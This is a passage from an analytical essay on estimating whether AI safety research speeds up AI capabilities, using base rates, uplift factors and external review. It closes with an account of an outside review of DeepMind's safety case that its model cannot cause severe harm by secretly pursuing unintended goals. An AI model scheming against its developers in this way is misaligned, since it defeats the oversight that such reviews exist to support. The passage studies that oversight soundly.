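But Ngo notes that the most likely other teams also consisted largely of safety researchers, who were telling themselves the same thing. Suppose three such teams are working on a method. If any one of them stopped, the others would deliver it two months later, so each team can fairly say that it sped up the method by only two months. If all three stopped, the method might take two more years. The three separate estimates add up to six months, a quarter of the joint effect. A comparison set that covers only what would have happened if each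 team had stopped alone will make the field look much less influential than it was. It should also include an estimate of what would have happened if all the safety teams working on the method had stopped.

Ngo's account is better evidence of which project led to which than of anyone's motives. He openly argues that the field went wrong, he relies partly on memory and private conversations, and he has retracted one claim about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But one of the people he writes about has come to a partly similar view. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on preference training at OpenAI and DeepMind, later left for the UK's AI Security Institute. In a post that Ngo quotes, Irving explained that safety research inside AI companies makes systems safer but also makes AI advance faster. He thought the arguments for doing it anyway were correct in many cases, but he felt uneasy living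 with them.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model. Researchers at Anthropic studied induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong post, describes what other people did with the finding. One commenter on the post points out that much interpretability research aims at a general understanding of models rather than at a particular problem.

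In December 2022, a different group of researchers presented H3, short for Hungry Hungry Hippos, a design for language models that can handle long texts more cheaply. Ordinary language models use attention, which relates every word to every other, so the computation grows with *n*² for a text of *n* words. With H3 it grows with *n* log *n*. For a text of 8,192 words, the ratio between the two is

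*n*² / (*n* log₂ *n*) = 8,192 / 13 ≈ 630,

although the real saving is different because each step costs a different amount in the two designs. The H3 paper credits the work on induction heads as an inspiration, and so does the paper on Hyena, a later design that builds on H3.

This is good evidence of influence, because the people who were influenced said so, but it is weak evidence of a large effect. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says the two designs probably wouldn't speed up AI much and were unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author still took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously afterwards.

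Others regard interpretability as a type of safety research that has had no measurable effect on the performance of leading models. One commenter on the post knew of several papers that credited interpretability for a capability advance, but of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. The same commenter warned against taking much comfort from this, because so few new ideas of any kind last that each case is weak evidence, and a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

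How much comfort is justified depends on how many projects someone has checked. If an assessor went through 104 interpretability projects and found that none had improved a leading model, the true rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/104) ≈ 2.8 percent,

at the usual 95 percent level. Nobody seems to have gone through them, and "none that I know of" is a weaker finding than "none". Interpretability should enter the comparison set with a low rate of known effects, but not with a rate of zero.

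### Step-by-step supervision

A model rewarded only for correct final answers may learn to reach them by faulty reasoning. Step-by-step supervision rewards each sound step instead, and safety researchers like it because people can check the steps. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI tested it on competition mathematics by training one grader on labels for individual steps and another on final answers. They then used each grader to pick from many attempted solutions to the same problems. The step grader picked a correct solution 78 percent of the time, and the answer grader did so 72 percent of the time.

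The OpenAI team regarded the better performance as good for safety, because developers would be more likely to adopt a safe method that also worked better. This is the easiest of the four cases to score at the time of publication, because the safety paper itself reports the capability gain.

Its later influence is much less clear. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The earlier work may have contributed to o1, but OpenAI didn't disclose how it had graded the model's reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which described its own reasoning model in early 2025, had mainly rewarded correct final answers and listed step graders among the methods that hadn't worked well. So the work produced a direct gain on a benchmark, but its link to the later breakthrough is weak.

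Step-by-step supervision is a form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that aim to help people supervise AI on tasks they can't easily check. Ngo suspects that supervising such tasks could be the next big bottleneck for capabilities. He expects most of these methods to be good enough to produce training data for current models, but not to supervise much more capable ones. This is a forecast, so it doesn't belong in a set of completed projects, but it is a reason to write down predictions for scalable oversight projects now.

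### Capability evaluations

An evaluation measures a model without changing it, so a before-and-after test would show no capability externality. The evaluation could still speed up progress by giving developers a target or by showing rivals and investors what has become possible.

GPQA, the science test that began as a tool for safety research and became a measure of general capability, is a plausible case, but the causal link is weak. Scores would have risen as models improved even if no developer had aimed at the test, and a developer who wanted a hard science test could have written one. Better evidence would be a developer's statement that it changed its training because of a poor GPQA score, or a jump in GPQA scores that didn't show up on similar questions the developer had never seen.

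A measurement can also attract people to a field. Before Amodei left OpenAI, he released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more computing power, data and model size. Ngo believes the paper did a lot to convince academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible. Benchmark scores would not reflect this effect, which is hard to separate from that of the impressive models released around the same time.

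### Choosing an outcome measure

The four histories' scores would depend on what the assessor counts. Step-by-step supervision clearly improved benchmark results but has not clearly been adopted. Interpretability work is cited in capability papers but is not known to have improved a leading model. GPQA contains no method that others could adopt.

| Measure | What it overcounts | What it undercounts |
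|---|---|---|
| Gain on a general benchmark | Gains that another method would have provided anyway | Later improvements by other people, and abilities that the benchmark doesn't test |
| Citations from capability papers | Citations that are polite or only give background | Influence that nobody credits or publishes |
| Patents | Patents that mention a paper only in passing | Recent work, and methods that companies keep secret |
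| Public code | Code that nobody but its authors uses | Private code, and ideas reused without the code |
| Adoption in frontier training | Methods that developers adopt only for safety | Insights that shape a model without being a named method |
| Expert panel | Effects of famous papers | Effects of papers that the experts have forgotten or never read |

Benchmark gains are the most direct measure, but they depend on the choice of tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception. The researchers checked whether the methods preserved ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions, but acknowledge that the methods may harm abilities they didn't measure. By the same reasoning, a method could improve an ability they didn't measure, such as planning.

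Citations are easy to count, but someone has to read them to find out why each one was made. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, tried to identify the reasons automatically, using words such as "extension" and "use", but gave up, partly because they couldn't establish the right answers to check the results against. In a simple count, a capability paper that cites a safety paper to disagree with it counts the same as one that builds on it, as H3 did.

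More sophisticated citation measures have other weaknesses. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, analysed 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, to find those that changed the direction of later work. The best of Huang's four measures identified heavily cited papers well, but it gave low scores to some important papers that developed an existing idea. One of these, a prize-winning paper on image generation, ranked in the 26th percentile. The 2017 paper on preference training also developed an existing idea, so a measure like this might well have missed it. Huang also counted only citations between ICLR papers, which would exclude a company's product.

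Patents that cite a paper tend to appear much later than code linked to it. Septiandri and colleagues studied 1,747 papers on topics such as fairness, privacy and explainability, published between 2015 and 2022. By their count, 97 of them (about 6 percent) had been cited in a patent and 860 (49 percent) were linked to public code. Code took about a year to appear on average, and patent citations took more than eight years, which is longer than most of the papers had existed. An assessor who relied on patents would therefore find no sign of later use for nearly every recent project.

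The 49 percent figure for code is probably too high. Septiandri and colleagues added tens of thousands of papers to their collection because those papers already had public code, and they dropped papers with few citations. The typical paper was linked to a single repository, which could easily have been the authors' own, so the link may show only that they published their code, not that anyone else used it. The study also left out benchmarks, so it doesn't cover evaluations like GPQA.

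Adoption by leading developers comes closest to what an assessor wants to know, but relying on it may mean counting a safety success as a harm. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, published by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, urged researchers to develop techniques that everyone would want because they make models better, as with preference training. Adoption is the goal of that strategy, so an assessor should also look for evidence that the adopted method raised general capabilities, ideally from a test that compares models trained with and without it. Companies rarely publish such tests for their best models.

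Expert panels can weigh evidence that no database holds, such as who took an idea from one lab to another. There is some reason to doubt their foresight, though. Huang found practically no correlation (at most 0.005 in either direction) between reviewers' scores and how much a paper later changed the direction of research. This is only indirect evidence about a panel that looks back knowing the outcome, since the reviewers had been asked to judge papers, not to predict their influence. But experts can also disagree in hindsight. Christiano and Ngo both worked at OpenAI and know the history well, yet they still disagree about how much preference training mattered to ChatGPT. A panel should give each member's estimate, because an average would hide such a disagreement.

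No single measure is good enough, but a quick one can help the assessor choose which projects to study closely. Suppose an assessor has 200 projects and finds 30 with citations from capability papers. Close study confirms that 10 of the 30 contributed to a capability gain. The assessor then studies a random 34 of the other 170 projects and finds one more that did. Since the sample is a fifth of those projects, that one case represents about five. The estimated base rate is 15 out of 200, or 7.5 percent, compared with 5 percent if the assessor had stopped at the citations. The correction is rough because it rests on one case, but without the random sample the assessor could not estimate how many such projects the citation search missed.

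### Which projects belong in the set

People who build a comparison set from memory will start with preference training, which they will probably remember because of its effect on capabilities. Choosing projects this way can greatly inflate their estimate of the base rate. If 5 of 100 safety projects raised capabilities, and 4 of those 5 became famous along with 6 of the other 95, the rate would be 40 percent among the famous projects, compared with 5 percent among all 100.

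A list compiled for another purpose is a better place to start. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026) uses 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, taken from three yearly reviews of technical safety research. An AI model rated 477 of them on how far their main result depended on having advanced models. Those ratings can't supply a base rate here, because we need to know the reverse, how far safety work advances the models. Following up a random sample of the list's entries could supply one.

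In the same study, researchers at the leading AI companies contributed to 36 percent of the publications with known affiliations but to 52 percent of the highly cited ones. Those companies can put a method straight into a product, so a set of well-known papers would lean towards projects with the shortest route to a capability gain and would be a poor guide for a university team.

The assessor should also classify each project by what its authors called it when they started. Many people would now describe preference training as ordinary capability work. If the assessor excludes it for that reason, along with every other safety project that turned out to improve capabilities, the base rate of capability gains will be zero by definition. Ngo gives a harder example, Anthropic's first paper, which presented a general language assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". The researchers had to build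 the assistant before they could study it. Since they described their aim as alignment, the assessor should include the paper in the set and count its capability gain.

Even a complete list of publications would leave out work that researchers kept to themselves. In a comment on *What just happened?*, a member of the research group ACS recalls a retreat in early 2023 where the group discussed giving language models a scratchpad to think on and better software for acting as agents. These seemed such obvious ways to improve capabilities that the group didn't write them up. The commenter says the group later had trouble keeping people and raising money, and that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". The most careful teams may therefore be the hardest to find, which would make the published record look worse than the field as a whole.

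Withheld ideas can also help us estimate what would have happened anyway. Ngo reports that a researcher known as Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning) more than a year before it became mainstream. As he understands it, she didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about speeding up capabilities. Other people found it anyway. If the account is right, publishing at once might have brought the technique forward by about a year, which is a far better estimate than most projects allow. Such cases aren't typical, because outsiders usually hear of a withheld idea only after someone else has discovered it. Ideas that would have stayed undiscovered for a decade are therefore missing from the comparison set.

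Secret work inside companies creates the opposite error. A company may use a published safety method in a model and never mention it, so the project stays in the set labeled "no known effect". The label "no effect" should be reserved for projects where there is evidence that developers tried the method and gained nothing.

### One project, two base rates

Any project belongs to many classes, and the classes can have different base rates. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. The calibration team from earlier, which wants a language model's confidence to match its accuracy, could describe its work as research on honesty or as a new way of training a model. In the invented figures below, the assessor has counted how many past projects of each kind raised general capabilities within three years.

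| Class | Projects | Raised capabilities | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on honesty and calibration | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| New training methods from safety teams | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| Projects in both classes | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Both descriptions are accurate, and the team will be tempted to use the one that gives 8 percent. The narrowest class resembles the project most closely, but it is nearly useless as a compromise because, with one case in three, its 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

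The team can reasonably choose a comparison class by asking which features of the project could cause a capability gain. A training method changes the model and may come with useful data, whatever the researchers intended. Aiming for honesty doesn't obviously prevent a capability gain. Training methods are therefore the better comparison class here, unless the team can explain why calibration training would behave differently, for example because it changes only the stated confidence and never the answer. In that case, the team could look for past training methods with the same restriction.

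The assessor should choose the class before calculating its base rate, and should publish the rates for any serious alternatives. Otherwise a team can switch to a more favorable class, as the Edinburgh tram's managers did when they moved their project into a category with a smaller uplift. If two classes are equally defensible, the assessor should report a range, here 8 to 30 percent, and whoever chooses the uplift factor will have to work with it.

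The problem also arises in real data. A tool that tests whether a model has memorised personal information could count as privacy or accountability research. In Septiandri and colleagues' data, patents had cited 7.4 percent of the privacy papers and 2.8 percent of the accountability papers, so the choice of label changes the base rate by a factor of 2.6.

### Effects that haven't arrived yet

Recent projects have had less time to affect anything. Leaving them out would waste the most relevant evidence, and counting them as harmless would make the base rate too low. Septiandri and colleagues faced the same difficulty with patents and used a method from medical statistics, the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It calculates the chance of an effect year by year, using only the projects that the assessor could observe in that year:

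share still without an effect = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …,

where *n* is the number of projects under observation and without an effect at the start of the year, and *d* is the number that have their first effect during it.

If 2 of 20 projects have an effect in the first year, the first term is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. Another 8 are only a year old, so the assessor can't follow them into the second year. That leaves 10, and if one of those has an effect in the second year, the second term is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The share still without an effect after two years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19 percent have had one. Dividing 3 by 20 would give 15 percent.

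This correction assumes that new projects will behave like old ones, which is doubtful in AI. Safety research already relies more on advanced models than it did a few years ago. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* reports that, in the set of 521 publications, 88 percent of the rated work from 2019 to 2022 needed no advanced model for its main result, or no model at all. The share fell to 61 percent in 2023 and has stayed close to that since. A method that researchers developed on a small image classifier in 2020 needed much more work before it could improve a leading system, while one tested on a current chatbot may need hardly any.

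AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. If agents can also adapt a published method to other purposes, its side effects will arrive sooner. Suppose that a side effect used to take five years to appear, on average, and now takes two and a half. If the chance is constant over time, the share of side effects that appear within two years rises from

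1 − *e*^(−2/5) ≈ 33 percent to 1 − *e*^(−2/2.5) ≈ 55 percent.

A two-year base rate from the older projects would then be about 40% too low, even if safety projects were no more likely than before to eventually have a side effect.

Faster research could also make each project matter less. If a rival's agents would find the same method within a month, publishing it gives the field a head start of at most a month. Ngo worries more about the combined effect. He argues that AI systems that are good at alignment research will also be good at capability research, and that if safety teams had been automating their work a few years ago, they could easily have invented reasoning models. An assessor should therefore give recent projects more weight and recalculate the base rates at least once a year, although the effects of the most recent projects are the hardest to see.

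## Choosing an uplift factor

Suppose the researchers on each of 60 past safety projects put the chance of a material capability externality, one large enough to matter, at 2 percent and called it negligible. If they were right, about one project should have had such an externality. A panel later studies all 60 and finds that 12 did. The base rate among projects that their researchers rated negligible is therefore 12/60, or 20 percent. These numbers are invented, as are all the figures for safety projects in this section.

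The author of a similar new project also says 2 percent. An assessor could correct this by multiplying the estimate:

corrected estimate = *k* × author's estimate,

where *k* is the base rate divided by the average estimate in the comparison set. Here *k* is 20/2 = 10, so 2 percent becomes 20. Planners uplift budgets in this way, which works because a cost has no upper limit. A probability does, and an author who said 15 percent would end up with 150.

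Multiplying the odds avoids this. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 2 percent is 0.02/0.98 and 20 percent is 0.20/0.80. The factor is

*m* = (0.20/0.80) / (0.02/0.98) = 12.25,

and for an author's estimate *p*,

corrected estimate = *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*).

A mathematical result favors this version. Suppose someone assigns a probability to each of many independent events, then learns how many happened but not which ones. The exact update multiplies each event's odds by a slightly different number. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (2021) shows that multiplying them all by the same number is a good approximation.

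The assessor could also average the author's estimate with the base rate:

corrected estimate = *w* × author's estimate + (1 − *w*) × base rate,

where *w* is the weight on the author's judgement, from 0 to 1. Unlike the other two corrections, this one lowers estimates that are above the base rate.

| Author's estimate | Estimate × 10 | Odds × 12.25 | Average with *w* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
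| 2% | 20% | 20% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 150% | 68% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 500% | 92% | 29% |

Evidence supports only the 2 percent row, because all 60 authors estimated 2 percent. The other rows assume that authors who give higher or lower estimates are wrong in the same way, which wasn't true of the NeurIPS authors who predicted whether their papers would be accepted.

Multiplying the estimate or the odds by an uplift factor also can't show which projects are dangerous. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that, for medical risk scores, this kind of recalibration changes the level of risk but not the ranking of patients.

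### When the author says "none"

Neither multiplying the probability by 10 nor multiplying the odds by 12.25 changes an estimate of zero. A researcher who answers "none" therefore gets no correction, while a more careful colleague's 2 percent becomes 20 percent. "None" is a common answer; about a tenth of the 2020 NeurIPS impact statements effectively opted out of the question.

An assessor could replace an estimate of zero with a minimum, but then the minimum determines the result. With a factor of 10, a minimum of 0.1 percent gives 1 percent, and a minimum of 1 percent gives 10 percent.

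Averaging does better, and there is a good argument for it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full risk is

*a* × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − *a*) × (risk if it is flawed),

where *a* is the chance that the argument is sound. This is a weighted average. An author who says "none" has set the first risk to zero, but the second half of the formula remains.

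Suppose the 60 authors had all said "none", each with an argument that would rule out an externality if it were sound. The 12 externalities must then have come from projects with flawed arguments. If the panel found flaws in 18 of the 60 arguments, the risk for a new project with a similar argument would be

0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (12/18) = 20 percent.

Doubt about an argument could also lower a risk estimate. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but reply that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any other figure is higher. That reasoning supports raising an author's estimate of "none" or 2 percent, but it wouldn't justify raising an estimate of 40 percent.

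### How much 60 projects can show

With 12 externalities in 60 projects, the 95 percent interval for the base rate runs from about 11 to 32 percent. The right multiplier for a 2 percent estimate could therefore be about 5 to 16, or about 6 to 23 if the assessor multiplies the odds rather than the probability.

If the panel had studied only 10 projects and found 2 externalities, the base rate would still be 20 percent and the multiplier still 10. But the interval for the base rate would run from 2.5 to 56 percent, so the multiplier could be anything from 1.3 to 28. The assessor would hardly know whether the authors' estimates needed correcting. If the true rate were 20 percent, a sample of 10 projects would also include no externalities 11 percent of the time. The formula would then give a factor of zero and reduce every estimate to zero.

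According to the UK government's 2020 update of its transport uplifts, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for meaningful results. That advice is for cost overruns, whose size carries more information than a yes-or-no outcome. With 6 externalities in 30 projects, the interval would still run from 8 to 39 percent.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for the panel's mistakes. If the panel wrongly flags one in ten harmless projects, about 5 of the 12 externalities it found are false alarms and the true rate is 11 percent. The uplift factor would then be between 5 and 6 instead of 10.

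With only 10 projects, an assessor should report the author's estimate next to the base rate and its interval rather than calculate a corrected figure.

### Estimates that are too low, or just too extreme

Even a large comparison set can mislead if all the estimates in it are low. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells, half of them cancerous, and estimated the probability that each cell was cancerous. Before the novices had help from an AI model, their answers were only slightly too low overall but far too extreme. According to the study's fitted curves, when the average novice said 2 percent, the true figure was about 26 percent, and when the novice said 98 percent, it was about 77 percent.

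Someone who checked only the 2 percent answers would conclude that novices underrate the risk of cancer thirteenfold. Multiplying all the odds to correct for this would push the 98 percent answers closer to certainty, when they should come down. The 60 safety projects could mislead in the same way, because every one of them had an author who said 2 percent. They show that a rating of "negligible" is unreliable, but not that safety researchers underrate risk in general. To correct higher estimates, an assessor needs projects that authors considered risky.

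### Setting the weight

An author's estimate deserves more weight the better such estimates separate bad cases from good ones. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of an editor who thinks a manuscript reads like a bestseller. If editors' impressions are unrelated to sales, the best forecast for every book is the average for books of its type. If impressions predict sales perfectly, the editor can trust them completely. Between these extremes, the less predictable sales are, the closer the forecast should be to the average. They offered this procedure as a suggestion and noted that it had not been systematically evaluated.

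We can't calculate a weight from the original 60 projects, because their authors all gave the same estimate. We don't need one if the new author also says 2 percent, since the 20 percent base rate already describes projects with that rating. Averaging it with the author's 2 percent would count the rating twice, so the 14.6 percent in the earlier table is too low.

Now suppose the assessor adds 40 projects whose authors put the risk at 30 percent. The weight is the difference between the two groups' actual rates, divided by the difference between their estimates. If the panel finds externalities in 14 of the 40, or 35 percent, then

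*w* = (35 − 20) / (30 − 2) ≈ 0.54.

The plain average still needs one change. If authors' estimates are too low across the board, averaging them with the base rate leaves some of that bias in. The assessor can remove it with

corrected estimate = base rate + *w* × (author's estimate − average past estimate),

where the base rate now covers all 100 projects and the average past estimate is 13.2 percent. The table shows three possible findings for the 40 riskier projects and what each would mean for a new author who says 10 percent.

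| Externalities in the 40 projects rated 30% | Weight | Base rate for all 100 | Corrected estimate for an author who says 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (20%) | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 14 (35%) | 0.54 | 26% | 24% |
| 19 (48%) | 0.98 | 31% | 28% |

With 8 externalities, the authors' ratings are worthless, so every new project gets the base rate. With 19, the authors distinguish riskier projects from safer ones well, but their estimates are all about 18 points too low. Plain averaging with a weight of 0.98 would leave the new author's estimate of 10 percent almost unchanged, although the estimate should nearly triple.

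This formula draws a straight line, so a very high estimate could still end up above 100 percent. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, use a version that can't:

corrected odds = δ × (author's odds)^γ.

Here δ multiplies the odds, γ makes the estimates more or less extreme, and past outcomes determine both. As long as γ is positive, an estimate of zero is still zero after the correction, so an author who says "none" needs separate treatment.

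Guthrie and Franck also warn that calibration alone is not enough. In the 2020–21 National Hockey League season, the home team won 53 percent of games. A forecast of a 53 percent chance of a home win in every game would have been well calibrated, but it would not have shown which games the home team was more likely to win. Similarly, if authors' ratings are worthless, a funder might end up with a corrected estimate of 20 percent for every project, which gives no reason to fund one over another.

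### Rare and very large harms

So far the estimates have concerned whether a project has a material externality, not how much harm it does. Suppose that 11 of the 12 externalities each did 1 unit of harm and the last did 200. The average over the 60 projects is

(11 × 1 + 1 × 200) / 60 ≈ 3.5 units.

The median is 0 because most of the projects did no harm. The 80th percentile, which British transport planners often use to be cautious, is also 0, and the 90th is 1. A correction based on the median would therefore add nothing, and even one that seems cautious would miss most of the harm.

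Infrastructure has a milder form of this problem. For British rail appraisals at the earliest stage, the UK government's median uplift is 19 percent, but the average overrun is 56 percent. Savings on some lines can help pay for overruns on others, but 48 harmless research projects don't offset the one that did 200 units of harm. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending, also warns that 90th-percentile estimates often miss rare, extreme outcomes.

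The average is the better guide to total harm, but it depends heavily on the one very harmful project, without which it would fall from 3.5 units to about 0.2. A comparison set that contains no disaster will therefore make the whole field look safe. Even if none of the 60 projects had caused a disaster, the true rate could be as high as 4.9 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so the set couldn't test an author's claim that the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000.

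For such claims, the assessor has to ask how often arguments of that kind fail. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if so, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider. It suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment contains an error, and concludes that this chance accounts for most of the upper bound on the risk. The best estimate may be lower than that bound, because an assessment can contain an error and still reach the right conclusion. The thousandfold correction also comes from two guesses, so it shouldn't be presented as a measurement.

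A funder that will accept very little risk might use 32 percent, the top of the base rate's interval, instead of 20 percent. This raises the multiplier from 10 to 16. It is a reasonable way to allow for a small comparison set, but the result is no longer the most likely figure, and the funder should report both figures. If the funder also sets a stricter limit for approval because the possible harm is so large, it may be counting the same concern twice.

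### How corrections go wrong

Researchers may lower their estimates if they expect a correction, like the railway planner who submitted £64 million instead of £100 million. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012) describes contractors doing the same as easy to imagine, but reports no actual cases.

Authors can gain more by deliberately lowering their risk estimates under some formulas than under others. With a tenfold multiplier, an author who lowers an estimate from 2 percent to 1 percent cuts the result from 20 percent to 10 percent. With an average that gives the author's estimate a weight of 0.3 and uses a base rate of 20 percent, the same change lowers the result only from 14.6 percent to 14.3 percent. A low weight therefore protects against gaming, but it also discounts the estimates of authors who know something important about their project.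 Under any formula, estimates made before the correction was introduced may be a poor guide to how authors behave once they know about it, so the assessor should recalculate the factor using newer estimates.

Reviewers can also correct an estimate that the author has already corrected. Suppose an author's first estimate is 2 percent, but she remembers that authors tend to be optimistic and writes 20. A reviewer who then multiplies the odds by 12.25 gets 75 percent. Peter Love has made a similar complaint about infrastructure, and Cantarelli and colleagues quote him describing reference class forecasting as a "contingency on a contingency". A self-assessment form can prevent this by asking for the unadjusted estimate and any adjustment on separate lines, and by naming one person responsible for the correction.

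An uplift is harder to choose when a team has removed a known risk. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* gives the example of a £100 million project with a 66 percent uplift, or £66 million. The planners then spend £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million. This raises the estimate to £110 million but cuts the uplift to £36 million, so the total falls from £166 million to £146 million.

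This is sensible if the uplift was meant to cover the £30 million problem, but a team can easily claim too large a reduction. The Edinburgh tram's managers cut their uplift by citing progress on 237 risks. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) allows a reduction only with firm evidence, such as a higher budgeted cost per mile than similar projects had.

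For a safety project, the evidence could come from the panel's notes on what caused each externality. Suppose 5 of the 12 happened only because the team released its training data. A new team that won't release any could fairly ask for a base rate of 7/60, or about 12 percent, but not for one as low as 2 percent.

Uniform corrections also penalise careful authors. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues analysed 4,000 projects from two sources. In one dataset practically every project went over budget, while the other showed little or no optimism. An uplift calculated from the first dataset would have needlessly inflated the estimates in the second.

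A careful safety team could ask for an exemption based on its own record, but the record would have to be long. If the true rate were 20 percent, a team would still have an 11 percent chance of 10 harmless projects in a row. The chance doesn't fall below 5 percent until 14 projects, and few teams have finished 14 projects that an outside panel has examined.

Larger organisations can measure their own errors. HM Treasury tells public bodies to base the adjustment on their past forecasts and to use its generic figures only if they have no such evidence. For this purpose, Homes England, the government's housing agency, commissioned reference class research on projects like its own.

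It isn't clear whether any AI lab or funder does something similar for dual-use risk. The funding calls described earlier don't ask applicants to estimate capability side effects, so they produce no estimates to correct. Labs have published too little about their internal reviews for outsiders to know whether they adjust researchers' estimates.

A lab that wanted to start right away would probably have to make up a factor, as construction forecasters have long done. According to the UK government's update, conventional forecasts often include a fixed contingency of 10 percent, which it criticises as arbitrary. Kahneman and Tversky add that such allowances are rarely large enough, because people stay too close to their initial estimate. In the 60-project example, an assessor who doubled the authors' 2 percent to be safe would still have been too low by a factor of five.

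The larger danger is that a reader who sees "4 percent, corrected for optimism bias" will assume that someone measured the bias. Anyone who publishes a corrected estimate should include the original, the interval, the number of past projects behind the factor and how the panel judged them. An assessor with no past projects to draw on can still write that the author's estimate of 2 percent is probably too low, by an unknown amount.

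## Sending the assessment to outside reviewers

External review is assessment by people who neither run the project nor gain from its approval. They might notice a side effect that the author never considered, which an uplift factor can't reveal because it only corrects a number. The calibration team could send them its self-assessment and training plan, then ask whether 15 percent is a sensible chance of a capability gain and what the plan leaves out.

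Whoever sets up the review has to decide when it takes place, what the reviewers see, who picks and pays them, and whether they can stop a project. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which outsiders predicted the capability externalities of safety projects and later learned the results, so the evidence comes from reviews of other things, including AI models, grant proposals, conference papers, roads and research on dangerous germs.

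### Before the work or before the paper

Reviewers who see the research plan can still change the method before it produces any capability gain. If the calibration team intends to train on questions with worked solutions, for example, a reviewer might notice that the solutions could teach the model to reason better, and the team could easily drop them. Reviewers who read the finished paper have the most information, because they can look at the results, but by then any capability gain already exists and they can only advise against publishing.

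Stanford University has tried reviewing AI research before funding it. Applicants to one of its AI grant programmes had to write a statement of the risks their project posed to society and how they would reduce them, then discuss it with a panel of academics from different fields before they could receive the money. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year, which covered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered their survey, 58 percent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Dual use was one of the issues the panel raised most often.

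So researchers will tolerate a review of their plans, and some will change them. The 58 percent figure is imprecise (its 95 percent interval runs from 37 to 77), and people who depend on a grant programme have a reason to be polite about it. A survey of applicants also can't show whether the panel's concerns were justified, or whether it missed more serious risks.

Plans also change after approval. The calibration team might switch to a larger model or add new training data halfway through. The reviewers could list in advance what would reopen the review, including any unexpected jump in a general benchmark score.

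### What reviewers may see

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outsiders describe their review of it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each worked on the review about a day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with the company, which clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

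The reviewers first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, which keeps one person's opinion from swaying the rest. Then they examined its scope and logic, built their own model of the system, and worked out how an AI model inside the company could cause harm. Two reviewers each took a branch of the argument, looked for reasons to doubt every step, and criticised each other's work. The team also checked whether the cited evidence supported the claims, and drafted arguments for the opposite conclusion.

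Many of the gaps the reviewers found were in the safety case's scope. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition (a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties). It covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the company had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

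The reviewers also found gaps in the evidence. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind's paper gave "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They easily found counterexamples, such as the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024.

This team examined a model, and a research project's self-assessment would be shorter and quicker to check. But at four person-months each, reviewing the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted at three companies would take one person almost 27 years. A lab would need a short review for most projects and a long one for a few.

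Because the reviewers had limited access, they also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had never done a missing piece of standard safety analysis or just hadn't published it. Outsiders with only the public text can find vague terms and weak steps in an argument, but they can't see unpublished evidence that might fix these problems.

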